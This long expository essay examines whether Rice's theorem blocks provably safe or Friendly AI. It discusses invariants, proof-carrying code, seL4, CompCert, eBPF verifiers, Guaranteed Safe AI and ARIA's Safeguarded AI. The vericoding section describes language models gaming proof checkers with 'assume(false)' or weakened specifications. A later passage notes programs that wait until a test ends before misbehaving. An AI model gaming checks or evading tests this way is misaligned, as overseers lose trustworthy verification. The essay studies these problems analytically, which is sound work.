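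In the fifth step, "we cannot predict which program this will become" is wrongly taken to mean "this may become any program at all". Self-modification gives a program no new computational powers, because a fixed program can always do the same work by storing the changing code as data and carrying out its instructions. A statement about all the later versions is then a statement about this one fixed program, and it may be easy or hard to prove, like any other. Programs can also be unpredictable without modifying themselves. Clark made this point in 2000 with his Goldbach program, which never changes its code.

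We can prove that a program never outputs H even when its later versions are arbitrary. Suppose an outer program stores the text of an inner program and runs it. The inner program may replace its own text with any other text, but whenever it tries to output H, the outer program outputs 0 instead. Nobody can predict what the inner program will become after a thousand rewrites, but we can be certain that H never appears, because all output passes through the outer program.

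This works because H is easy to recognise and the inner program cannot modify the outer one. Neither condition is likely to hold for an advanced AI. Nobody knows how to write a filter that recognises harmful acts in general, and an AI that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite the filter. It would then need a rule for deciding which replacements to accept. Finding such a rule is a real difficulty for Friendly AI, but Rice's theorem rules out only a rule that accepts all the good replacements and rejects all the others.

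### Give up on proof, or stop fearing runaway improvement?

People who accepted the objection disagreed about what to do. One response was to stop asking for proof. Clark thought that all we can do is "hope for the best". Legg gave a more practical reason in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In the essay, Yudkowsky described how he had come to think that he should not go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe. Legg understood this as a plan to solve Friendliness completely before building a powerful AI, and he called it risky. He wrote that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things and take longer than the people building the first powerful AI. He preferred to make that first AI as safe as possible.

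This argument does not depend on computability. It would hold equally well if every safe program had a short proof of its safety, so long as finding the proof took too long. A reply in the same thread gave the obvious answer that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. Another commenter held that any robust solution would have to involve proofs about code, since a single arithmetic overflow could raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^−3 to 10^50. Not all defenders of proof demanded certainty. One would count a plan as a design for Friendly AI, though perhaps not a very good one, if its makers *knew* that it had a 1% chance of success.

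The other response was to apply the theorem to the AI itself. In *Runaway AI not likely*, posted to the Extropy mailing list in April 2023, LaForge (2023) accepted that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to contain or align an AI by working on its code. But he argued that the theorem also hinders the fast, repeated self-improvement that Yudkowsky fears. Even an AI that is an expert programmer cannot know in advance whether its new code will work on all inputs or trap it in an endless loop, so it will have to test and debug, which takes time and resources. LaForge thought that such self-improvement would require at least two AIs, which would take turns improving each other and restore each other from backup when something went wrong. He concluded that runaway improvement is possible but unlikely.

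This is partly right. If the theorem prevented us from proving anything about an AI's code, it would also prevent the AI from proving anything about its next version, however clever it was. But both arguments contain the same mistake about quantifiers, because the AI does not have to judge arbitrary programs. Suppose it wants a faster version of itself that gives the same outputs. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program ever halts, by comparing that program with one that never does. The AI can avoid this problem by making only the kinds of changes that it knows will preserve its outputs, such as replacing x + x + x with 3x.

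More importantly, an AI can improve itself without proving anything. It can write a new version, run it on a thousand sample tasks with a time limit, keep it if it does better, and otherwise go back to the old one. An endless loop does no harm, because the time limit stops it and the old version takes over. This needs a timer and a backup, like Powell's separate thread, rather than a second AI.

LaForge argues that Rice's theorem requires testing programs instead of reading their code. But the theorem does not favour testing over reading. A testing procedure is also an algorithm, so the theorem limits it too, and no finite number of tests can confirm that a program is right on infinitely many inputs. Tests can still show that one version is usually better than another, which is often all that improvement requires. How fast an AI could improve this way depends on how long the tests take and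 how often they mislead, neither of which can be determined from Rice's theorem. LaForge also claims that no single AI can become superhuman at every task. This does not follow from the theorem, because a program can be good at something without anyone being able to prove it.

Improvement by trial can also succeed despite many mistakes. Suppose that 600 of a thousand rewrites each make a program 2% faster, while the other 400 each make it 1% slower but still pass the tests. The program ends up about 2,600 times as fast (1.02^600 × 0.99^400). No real program could keep getting faster at this rate, but the example shows that gains can offset errors in speed. They may not offset errors in goals, since lasting damage to goals accumulates, as Wilson feared.

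The difficulty of verifying changes would probably slow some AIs much more than others. An AI built to preserve its goals has a reason to refuse a rewrite it cannot check, even one that looks very useful, while an AI built without that concern can try the rewrite and see whether it runs faster. LaForge has other reasons to doubt runaway improvement, such as the need for new data and for hardware that would be hard to acquire unnoticed. At best, the argument from Rice's theorem gives us a reason to expect caution from the AIs that were already trying to stay friendly.

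## The reply that a designer can choose a verifiable program

People who defend the search for proofs usually accept Rice's theorem and deny that it stands in a designer's way. To build a safe AI, a designer needs this to be true:

*There is a sound verifier V, and a program that V accepts and that does the job.*

Rice's theorem guarantees that V will fail on some other program, but a designer does not have to build that program. Programmers can also write code that is easier to verify, as CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out.

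The hard part of the designer's statement is the requirement that the program "does the job". Without it, the statement is trivially true, because V can accept the one-line program that prints 0. The full statement is true if the job is to be a calculator, but nobody knows whether it is true if the job is to be a friendly AI. So the reply rebuts a supposed proof that friendly AI is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that friendly AI is possible.

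### The objection would also forbid a calculator

*Design, Implement and Verify*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from the objection that friendliness is a function that takes an AI and returns yes or no, and that by Rice's theorem this function is undecidable. The post replies that the same argument would seem to rule out writing any useful software. Programmers can write useful software because they develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and asking whether it works.

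One reader replied with the example of addition. Take any machine T, and write a program that receives two whole numbers a and b and does the following:

1. Run T for a steps.
2. If T has halted, output a + b − 1.
3. Otherwise, output a + b.

This program adds correctly if and only if T never halts. If T halts after 1,000 steps, the program is right when a is below 1,000 and wrong otherwise, so a few tests with small numbers would not reveal the error. Adding two numbers correctly is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

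Chip designers can prove that an arithmetic circuit adds, which the objection's reasoning implies is impossible. The reasoning must therefore be invalid, and it is equally invalid when applied to friendliness. The reader explained that someone building a calculator wants a single program that adds, which is easy to find, and doesn't want to sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't.

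Finding a friendly program is not easy. Everyone agrees what addition is, and a program for it fits on one line. The addition example refutes the argument from Rice's theorem, but it is not evidence that people agree what friendliness is or that a friendly program could be as short.

The post draws a stronger conclusion, that there is no point in trying to verify an "arbitrarily complex, opaque blob after the fact". This may be good engineering advice, but it does not follow from Rice's theorem, which has nothing to do with when we verify a program. A program has the same proofs whether we wrote it or found it on the internet, though we are more likely to know how a proof might go if we designed the program.

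### Programs written for a purpose

The main reason to expect that designers can find proofs is that people write programs for a purpose and usually have reasons to believe that the programs will serve it. Those reasons amount to a rough proof, and with enough patience someone can fill in the details until a machine can check it. A programmer who has no such reasons should not run the program where a failure would matter.

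Even a well-written program can be hard to verify, because sometimes its purpose is to investigate a hard question. The earlier program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem is short and clear, and its author would know what it was for, but for centuries nobody could have explained why it never outputs H. The designer of a controller can avoid this difficulty by not making safety depend on an open problem in mathematics.

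There is also no accepted, precise definition of the kind of program that people write on purpose. Researchers in program verification have to assume that such programs are easier to verify than arbitrary ones, and they choose their methods accordingly. This assumption is empirical. It has held for some quite complicated software, but it is less certain for an AI produced by training, since there may be no programmer who can say why the AI works.

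### Deciding, finding and checking

"Verifying a program" can mean deciding whether any given program is safe, finding a proof that a particular program is safe, or checking an existing proof. Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that decides safety for all programs.

Finding a proof by trying every possible text may take far too long, since there are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of 100 bits. *Provably safe systems*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, points out that splitting the goal in two makes the search much shorter. Two separate searches through strings of 50 bits cover only about 2 × 10^15 candidates in total. The saving depends on knowing where to split, and Yudkowsky assigned that task to the human engineer who chooses the next lemma.

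A proof checker can be a very short program. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. People can read 300 lines carefully. This matters because a proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it, and an enormous checker would need its own verifier.

A practical verifier combines these tasks and accepts that it will sometimes fail. The post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* drew a reply along these lines from redlizard, a LessWrong commenter who favours proofs of software. The halting problem, redlizard wrote, excludes only an analyser that can always answer "secure" or "insecure". It is perfectly possible to write one that sometimes answers "uncertain" and asks the programmer to improve the program. Such an analyser can be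 sound, though not complete. (redlizard added that Löb's theorem, unlike the halting problem, does place real limits on proofs about AI.)

### An invariant for a short loop

Proofs about programs that run for a long time usually rely on an invariant, as Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI does. Here is a small controller that keeps reading numbers:

1. Set x to 0.
2. Read the next whole number n.
3. Add 2n to x.
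4. If x is 7, output H.
5. Go back to line 2.

We want to prove that the program never outputs H. There are infinitely many sequences of numbers it might read, so we cannot try them all.

The obvious invariant is "x is not 7". This is always true, but we cannot prove it directly. If all we know is that x is not 7, then x might be 5, and reading a 1 would turn it into 7. We need an invariant that says more, and "x is even" will do:

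- After line 1, x is 0, which is even.
- If x is even before line 3, it is even afterwards, because 2n is even and the sum of two even numbers is even. No other line in the loop changes x.
- 7 is odd, so if x is even, line 4 does not output H.

Therefore x is even every time the controller reaches line 4, so the controller is safe. Nobody can predict the value of x after a trillion rounds without knowing what the controller has read, but the proof doesn't require that prediction. It has the same three steps however long the controller runs.

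Thinking of the invariant "x is even" takes insight, but a machine can check the three steps. Rice's theorem affects only the search for the invariant. The program Q runs a machine M on an input w and outputs H if M halts, so its natural invariant is "M has not halted yet". If Q is safe, this is always true, but proving that every step preserves it may be as hard as any problem in mathematics. No general method finds a provable invariant for every safe program. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing the invariant first and then writing only lines that preserve it.

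Yudkowsky's plan has the same structure, but with rewrites instead of rounds of a loop. It is much harder to carry out, partly because nobody has a formula for friendliness to replace "x is even".

### Proof-carrying code

Because a proof is easier to check than to find, the person who runs a program can also leave someone else to prove it safe and then check the proof. George Necula published a method based on this in 1997, called *proof-carrying code*. One of its early uses was for packet filters, small programs that a user installs in the core of an operating system to select some of the data arriving over a network. A faulty filter could crash the whole machine.

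The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as "never write outside your own memory". The producer writes a program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's computer derives, from the program itself, the statement that must be true for the program to obey the policy. It then checks that the attached proof proves this statement, and runs the program only if it does.

The receiver must work out the statement to be proved independently, because otherwise a dishonest producer could attach a valid proof about some other program. Suppose the producer sends our controller with the invariant "x is even", and somebody tampers with the controller on the way. If they change line 3 to "Add n to x", the step showing that x stays even fails, and the receiver rejects the program. If they change the 7 in line 4 to a 9, every step still holds because 9 is also odd, so the receiver accepts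 the altered program, which is also safe.

So the receiver need not trust the producer, or even know who the producer is, which is why the method appeals to people who worry about AI. A very capable AI might write programs that no human can follow, for reasons that no human can guess, and a simple checker could still confirm that they obey the policy, because the producer does the hard work. But the assurance covers only what the policy mentions, so a filter that never writes outside its own memory may still pick out the wrong data.

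### A kernel and a compiler

Two well-known projects show that designers can choose verifiable programs even for serious software, not just five-line loops, and show roughly how much effort this takes.

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do with the computer's memory. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof of it in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, and the proof runs to about 200,000 lines. They wrote it in Isabelle, a system that helps people to construct proofs and checks every step. The whole effort took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof of seL4 and the rest into tools that others could use again.

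They proved that the C code always behaves as a more abstract specification of the kernel allows. This implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes and never runs past the end of a block of memory. The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates the C into machine code), the assembly code and the startup code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some versions of the kernel by comparing the compiler's output with the C.

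Further proofs established that seL4 stops programs from altering memory they have no permission to alter. seL4 is a real example of the outer program described earlier, which replaced every H with a 0. The guarantee holds for any program that runs on seL4, because a kernel can recognise and prevent writes to forbidden memory.

CompCert is a C compiler whose main author, Xavier Leroy, described its correctness proof in 2009. The proof shows that whenever CompCert successfully compiles a program, the machine code behaves as the original program specifies. It does not cover programs containing mistakes whose effect the C language leaves undefined. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, about three quarters of which were proof.

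Xuejun Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert independently, using a tool that generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers. They reported in 2011 that it had found more than 325 bugs in widely used compilers. It found errors in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. About six years of computer time produced no case of wrong code from the verified parts. This is good evidence that the proof kept such errors out of the parts it covered, and that any remaining errors are likely to be in the parts it did not cover.

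seL4 has held up under deliberate attack. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 statement of aims for a British research programme, reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter, during a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

But verification takes a lot of work. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. At its rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a million lines would take nearly 1,300 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size. Ammann writes that effort has historically scaled worse than one would like.

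The assumptions can fail as well. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let ordinary processors leak secrets through small differences in timing. A proof that a program gives the right outputs does not protect against this. redlizard later spent some time trying to work out how to prove software free of such leaks, even assuming the processor and operating system had none, and got "mostly nowhere".

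### Proofs written by AI

If people are too slow at writing proofs, AI systems might write them instead. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this on thousands of small programming tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025). "Vericoding" is their word for producing a program from a formal specification, together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. They tested nine language models. A model usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

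The tasks came in three languages. Dafny and Verus (which is for Rust programs) fill in most proof steps automatically once someone supplies hints such as invariants. Lean leaves more of the proof to the writer.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

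People usually quote the figures in the last column, which measure what the nine models can do between them. That is considerably more than any one model managed. Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote code easily but had trouble with the proofs, especially with choosing invariants.

They also tried the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct. A single model reached 89%, up from a best result of 68% in June 2024. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) told an audience that success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 68% was one model's score and the 96% again combines several models. Single-model success rose by 21 percentage points, which is still fast.

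A low success rate matters less here than in most tests of AI. When a proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, so a failure takes up time but does no harm. The worry is that the checker will accept something it should not. A model could write `assume(false)`, which tells the checker to take a falsehood for granted, and any conclusion follows from a falsehood. It could also weaken the specification until nothing was left to prove. Bursuc and colleagues blocked both tricks by searching the answers for forbidden commands and not letting the models edit the specification.

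Weak specifications were harder to eliminate. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of the successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the model had correctly proved something other than what people had wanted. For example, a specification for sorting might require a list in increasing order without requiring that it contain the original items, in which case a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

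Typical solutions were also under 100 lines long, whereas seL4 is about 90 times that size, and longer solutions failed more often. But every model in the test is now more than a year old. Newer ones very probably do better, though they may still be unable to produce a proof like seL4's without help. Tegmark said in November 2025 that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were working on a larger target, the messaging app Signal.

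### Safety programmes that rest on the reply

Tegmark and Omohundro base a plan for controlling superhuman AI on this reply. They want the world's powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety standards. A machine that synthesises DNA, for example, would not operate without a proof that the job was safe. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs. Humans would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and no AI would write the proof checker.

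Under this plan, the programs that carry proofs would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do something, and then it or another AI would turn what it had learned into code. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark compared this with asking a scientist who has discovered how to steer a rocket to write the method down, instead of putting him at the controls. He conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to write down a larger fraction of what they have learned.

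Converting what a neural network has learned into a verifiable program is the weakest part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. People cannot write down most of what they know about recognising a face, and much of what makes an AI useful may be similarly hard to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that the conversion might require an AI that is already at human level, by which time it could be too late.

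They also argue that proof is the *only* way to be secure. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, they claim, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. This is false for machines with unlimited memory, because the program D from earlier is safe although the formal system it was built to defeat cannot prove that it is. They rely on the fact that real computers have finitely many states. This guarantees that a true safety property has a proof, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find.

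A broader proposal followed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others. The paper defines a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

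Our running example needed no world model, because H is a symbol and we can see from the program whether it appears. To prove that a controller obeys "Do not cause a power cut", however, we need a description of the power grid, and the proof is only as reliable as that description. Under the definition, the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not describe the whole world. Where it cannot be exact, it should err on the side of caution.

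Critics of these plans mostly accept that designers can choose verifiable programs, but they attack the world model. redlizard, though keen on proofs of software, called some of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals "wildly unrealistic". A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that it will never send a series of harmless-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet would require a description of every system the program might reach, including the bugs nobody has found. We could prove that a program never affects anything, but such a program would be useless. Biology is much harder to describe than software, which can at least be known down to the last bit.

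The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the three components only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time thinking directly about what might go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly urges extreme scepticism about claims that such methods will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI.

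Moving the problem can still help. The assumptions behind seL4 fit in a short list, and an engineer can use the list to see where to look for what the proof might have missed. A world model could help in the same way with a power grid, whose physics engineers understand fairly well. It is much less clear how one would help with an AI that talks to millions of people, because nobody can write down even roughly how those people will react.

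The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 and grew out of Dalrymple's proposal to ARIA. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. An AI would act only through a verified "gatekeeper", and the organisers hoped that a successful demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

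The plan has since changed. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the best general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. Ammann, his successor as director, says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely than before.

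Cybersecurity is now the programme's first priority. Dalrymple's favoured test case was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid, the water supply and air traffic control. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be infeasible. A separate team will try to break each component. The programme is due to end in late 2027. If it succeeds, software like seL4 will be more common and cheaper. That would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into important systems, but proving that a firewall works does not show whether the AI that wrote it is friendly.

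## What is lost by accepting only programs with proofs

A designer who runs only programs with proofs of safety will reject some safe programs. How much is lost depends on which programs are rejected and whether one with a proof could have done the same work.

Ideally, a verifier would be sound and complete, and would always halt. No verifier for safety can have all three properties, and even some pairs are impossible. A verifier can be complete and always halt if it doesn't have to be sound. For example, a test could run a program for a thousand steps on each of a thousand inputs and accept it if H never appears. This test always halts and accepts every safe program, but it also accepts a program that first outputs H at step 1,001.

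Allowing the verifier to run forever on some programs helps less. With unlimited time, it can detect every unsafe program but still can't confirm every safe one. A designer who insists on soundness therefore has to give up completeness, however long the verifier runs.

### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a systematic way to give up completeness. The verifier runs a program on rough descriptions that cover all the values its variables might have, rather than on particular values. If the descriptions rule out H, the program is safe. Otherwise the verifier rejects the program, even though it may be safe.

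The earlier controller starts with x = 0, repeatedly reads a number n and adds 2n to x, and outputs H if x is ever 7. If n is never negative, a verifier that describes x by its range finds only that x is 0 or more. That range includes 7, so the verifier rejects the controller. A verifier that records whether x is odd or even finds that x starts even and stays even. Another pass through the loop would not change this description, so the verifier can stop, although the controller never does. It accepts the controller because 7 is odd.

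Another program reads a whole number n, sets x to n², and outputs H if x is 7. It is safe because 7 is not a square, but a verifier cannot prove this from the range of x or from whether x is odd or even. It can prove it from the remainder when x is divided by 4, because squares always leave 0 or 1 and 7 leaves 3. A designer can keep adding properties like this for the verifier to track, but the verifier becomes slower and more complicated, and it will never accept every safe program.

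Linux uses a verifier of this type for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system, like the packet filters used in early work on proof-carrying code. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that each program uses memory safely and halts on all inputs. *SafeBPF* (2024) says the verifier makes two passes. The first rejects programs that contain unbounded loops or exceed a limit of a million instructions for privileged users and 4,096 for others. The second simulates the program and tracks whether each value is a memory address or a plain number. The sum of two addresses counts as a plain number, so the verifier rejects any program that then uses it as an address.

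*Keel* attributes some rejections of safe programs to verifiers that track each value separately. For example, suppose a program copies x into y and outputs H only if x and y differ. A verifier that records only that both lie between 0 and 10 cannot rule out H, but one that also records "x = y" can.

These refusals affect programs that people need. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that programmers had made to popular eBPF projects to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. The most common solution, used in 27 cases, was to split a large program into smaller ones. The developers of BMC, which speeds up the data-caching system Memcached, had to split their code into seven programs. But the study looked only at cases where programmers found a workaround, so it can't measure how often the verifier refuses safe programs or how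 often people give up.

Making the verifier accept more programs also has risks. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier is large and changes with every release, and that a logical error in it can let unsafe programs through. Two projects instead attach proofs to programs, and *Keel* reports that this has made it possible to accept thousands of safe programs that the kernel previously refused. But *Keel* also found 13 previously unknown bugs in the proof checker inside the kernel, some of which could let in unsafe programs, so even a sound method can fail because of errors in the software that implements it.

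### An unlimited program that never outputs H

A program with a provable property need not be limited in what it can learn or compute. The earlier outer program, which replaces every H from its inner program with 0, has a provable property, yet it is an *interpreter*, a program that can carry out the instructions of any program it receives. It is therefore a counterexample to Waser's dilemma, that a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties but never both.

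The filter does not reduce what the interpreter can compute, because the inner program can still express any result by encoding it. For example, it can represent every symbol as a string of 0s and 1s, with 01 for H. The inner program can also learn from its inputs and rewrite itself without limit, so unbounded learning is compatible with at least one provable property.

The same code shows why filtering for friendliness is harder. Suppose a machine receives the output, decodes 01 as H, and carries out the forbidden command. The harm happens even though the interpreter never output H. Harm depends on what an output causes, and many different outputs can cause the same thing. A filter for harm would have to predict the consequences of each output, including what people will do after reading it.

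A designer could allow only a few outputs, such as "open the valve" and "close the valve", and study the effects of each. This might work for a chemical plant, but a general assistant limited to two outputs would not be much use. Deleting an output can also do harm, for example when a friendly AI has what might be a duty to warn someone about a fire and a filter removes the warning. A filter also cannot ensure that the AI gives a warning when one is needed.

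### Programs that always halt

The dilemma also suggests that a designer who gives up unlimited computing power will get provable properties. The natural way to try this is to use a language in which every program halts, such as one where a program must fix each loop's number of repetitions before the loop starts.

Requiring a proof that every program halts reduces what programs can compute, because a language with this restriction normally cannot express its own interpreter. If the programs in the language are numbered and one of them can run program n on input n for every n, then another program in the language, g, can do the same and add 1 to the result. If g is program number k, its output on input k must be one more than itself, which is impossible because g always halts with a definite output.

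Safety remains undecidable even in such a language. The earlier program, which runs M for n steps and outputs H if M has halted by then, can be written in it, and that program is safe exactly when M never halts.

Some other questions become decidable when every program in a language is certain to halt. For example, we can find out whether a program outputs 0 on input 0 by running it. This property is semantic and non-trivial, so Rice's theorem does not hold for such languages. Matos (2016) notes this for one such class in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*.

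Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which properties are decidable in such a language. They are all combinations of properties of two kinds. The first kind fixes the program's outputs on the first few inputs. The second limits how complex the outputs are, where the complexity of a finite list of outputs is the lowest number assigned to any program whose outputs begin with that list. A program has a property of this second kind if, for every n, the complexity of its first n outputs is at most h(n), where h is a chosen function that never decreases and grows without bound.

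This requires only a finite number of checks. The complexity of program number i's outputs is never more than i, because program i itself produces them. Once h(n) reaches i, the outputs can no longer exceed the limit, so we have to check only the smaller values of n. We cannot build "never outputs H" from these two kinds of property in a way that makes it decidable. So it can be very hard to prove that no request will ever make a controller output H, even if the controller handles each request in a short, predictable time.

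### The rulebook theorem

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these limits to an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether to run them. The programs can carry out any computation and have unlimited time and memory. A rulebook is a finite text together with a procedure that checks finite certificates and always halts. A formal system with a proof checker is one example. A rulebook covers a program if some certificate for that program passes the check.

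He considers three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. For the first rule, a rulebook can cover exactly the programs that violate it, because a certificate can identify the step at which the violation happens, but no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that comply. For the other two, no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that do not.

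No rulebook can confirm every program that obeys the rule of answering all requests, or every program that breaks it. Two programs built from a machine M show why. The first responds to request number n by running M for n steps, then loops forever if M has halted and answers 0 otherwise. It answers every request exactly when M never halts, so a rulebook that covered all the compliant programs would also confirm that M never halts whenever that is true, which is impossible. The second program ignores the content of the request, runs M, and answers 0 if M halts. It breaks the rule exactly when M never halts, so a rulebook that covered all the violations is impossible for the same reason.

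A program might publish 0 immediately if a secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs M and publishes 0 only if M halts. If M never halts, the program reveals the secret by publishing nothing, but watching it for a finite time cannot establish that it will never publish.

This makes friendliness harder than safety, because a friendly AI would presumably have duties as well as prohibitions. Someone watching a program can see when it outputs H, but they can't see that an AI has broken a duty to help a patient eventually, because it might still help later. A deadline solves this, because everyone can see when the AI has missed it. Pérez-Acle similarly advises rule-writers who want evidence that can confirm compliance to require a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else.

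He also estimates that a sound rulebook with a checking procedure n bits long misses a safe program of about n bits. That program is a version of the earlier program D, built from that procedure. He built such programs for four simple checkers between 64 and 409 characters long, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, since one can run a program until the limit. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than running the program that long. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so if the checker answers well before the limit, it is wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program until the limit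 was right, and the faster ones were wrong every time.

The paper is a preprint whose sole author describes its ingredients as classical. Its main result about prohibitions is the earlier asymmetry between safe and unsafe programs, to which it adds the treatment of secrets and requests and the estimate of size. Its forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm", so, like the results about H, it does not address the difficulty of defining friendliness.

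Pérez-Acle does not conclude that gatekeepers are useless. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and no unsafe ones, though it may omit other safe programs. Such a list is easy to write if the only required programs are those that load a number and return it, but impossible if every safe program is required. How much is lost by demanding proof therefore depends on what people need programs to do.

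### Does anyone need the refused programs?

D is unnecessary because a one-line program that prints 0 does the same thing. Some defenders of proof go further and conjecture that every correct program has a provably correct equivalent that is hardly any slower.

A designer who demands proofs of safety loses some safe programs, but nothing that those programs could compute. The designer can add a filter to any safe program that deletes H from its output. The new program is provably safe, and it gives the same outputs as the old one because a safe program never outputs H.

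The conjecture fails for the duty to answer every request. Take a sound formal system and list all the programs that it can prove will always answer a request with a number: p₀, p₁, p₂, and so on. Define g(n) as the answer of pₙ to request n, plus 1. Every program on the list always answers, so g can always be calculated. But no program on the list computes g, because if pₖ did, its answer to request k would be one more than itself. So there is no program for g that the system can prove always answers.

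This loss has little practical importance. Suppose a program answers request n in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. We can add a timer that stops it after 2ⁿ steps and outputs 0 if it has not finished. The new program gives the same answers, and we can prove that it always answers. This works for any time limit that the formal system can prove finite. We lose only functions, like g, that take longer than every such limit to compute on some inputs, which makes them far too slow to be useful.

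However, the filter and the timer do not show that the answers are right. If the timer stops a program too early, the output of 0 may be wrong. When the correctness of an answer depends on an unsolved problem, it may be impossible to prove any candidate program correct, even if one of them is.

Pérez-Acle's example, which he calls "short, legible, and entirely ordinary", is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. The search is ordinary, but the dangerous action at the end is not, and a designer could leave it out. A more natural example is a controller that obeys only commands with a valid digital signature. It is secure only if forging signatures is hard, which nobody has proved for the public-key signatures in everyday use. The designer can add this as an assumption, but then the proof guarantees security only if the assumption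 is true.

None of the theorems implies anything about how common such cases are. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and methods that never accept an unsafe program certified 98.2% of them as safe. He also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only about 1.6% were unsafe, and nearly all of those performed the forbidden operation early. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but 32 steps missed only 0.2%. No test of 128 steps or more missed any. (These figures leave out programs whose behaviour he could not determine.)

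This is evidence that hard cases are rare among short random programs. It is weak evidence about useful programs, because a program that solves a difficult problem is nothing like a random list of instructions. Crude rules also reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple finite kind. A rule that accepted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

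The eBPF verifier's refusals are better evidence about programs people want, but most of them reflect the limits of that one verifier, and a better one could accept many of the same programs. Nobody knows what fraction of the programs useful to an advanced AI have proofs short enough to find.

Programs written to defeat a verifier are a serious danger to a test that runs a program for a while and then trusts it, because the program can wait to misbehave until the test is over. A sound verifier simply refuses such programs.

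### Proof during construction and proof afterwards

The worry about rejecting safe programs that lack proofs is more serious when nobody designed the program, because there may be no reasoning to turn into a proof.

Suppose a computer searches through many programs and keeps those that never output H when the input n is any whole number from 0 to 39. It keeps these two:

- Output H if n³ − n is not divisible by 6, and otherwise output 0.
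- Output H if n² + n + 41 is not prime, and otherwise output 0.

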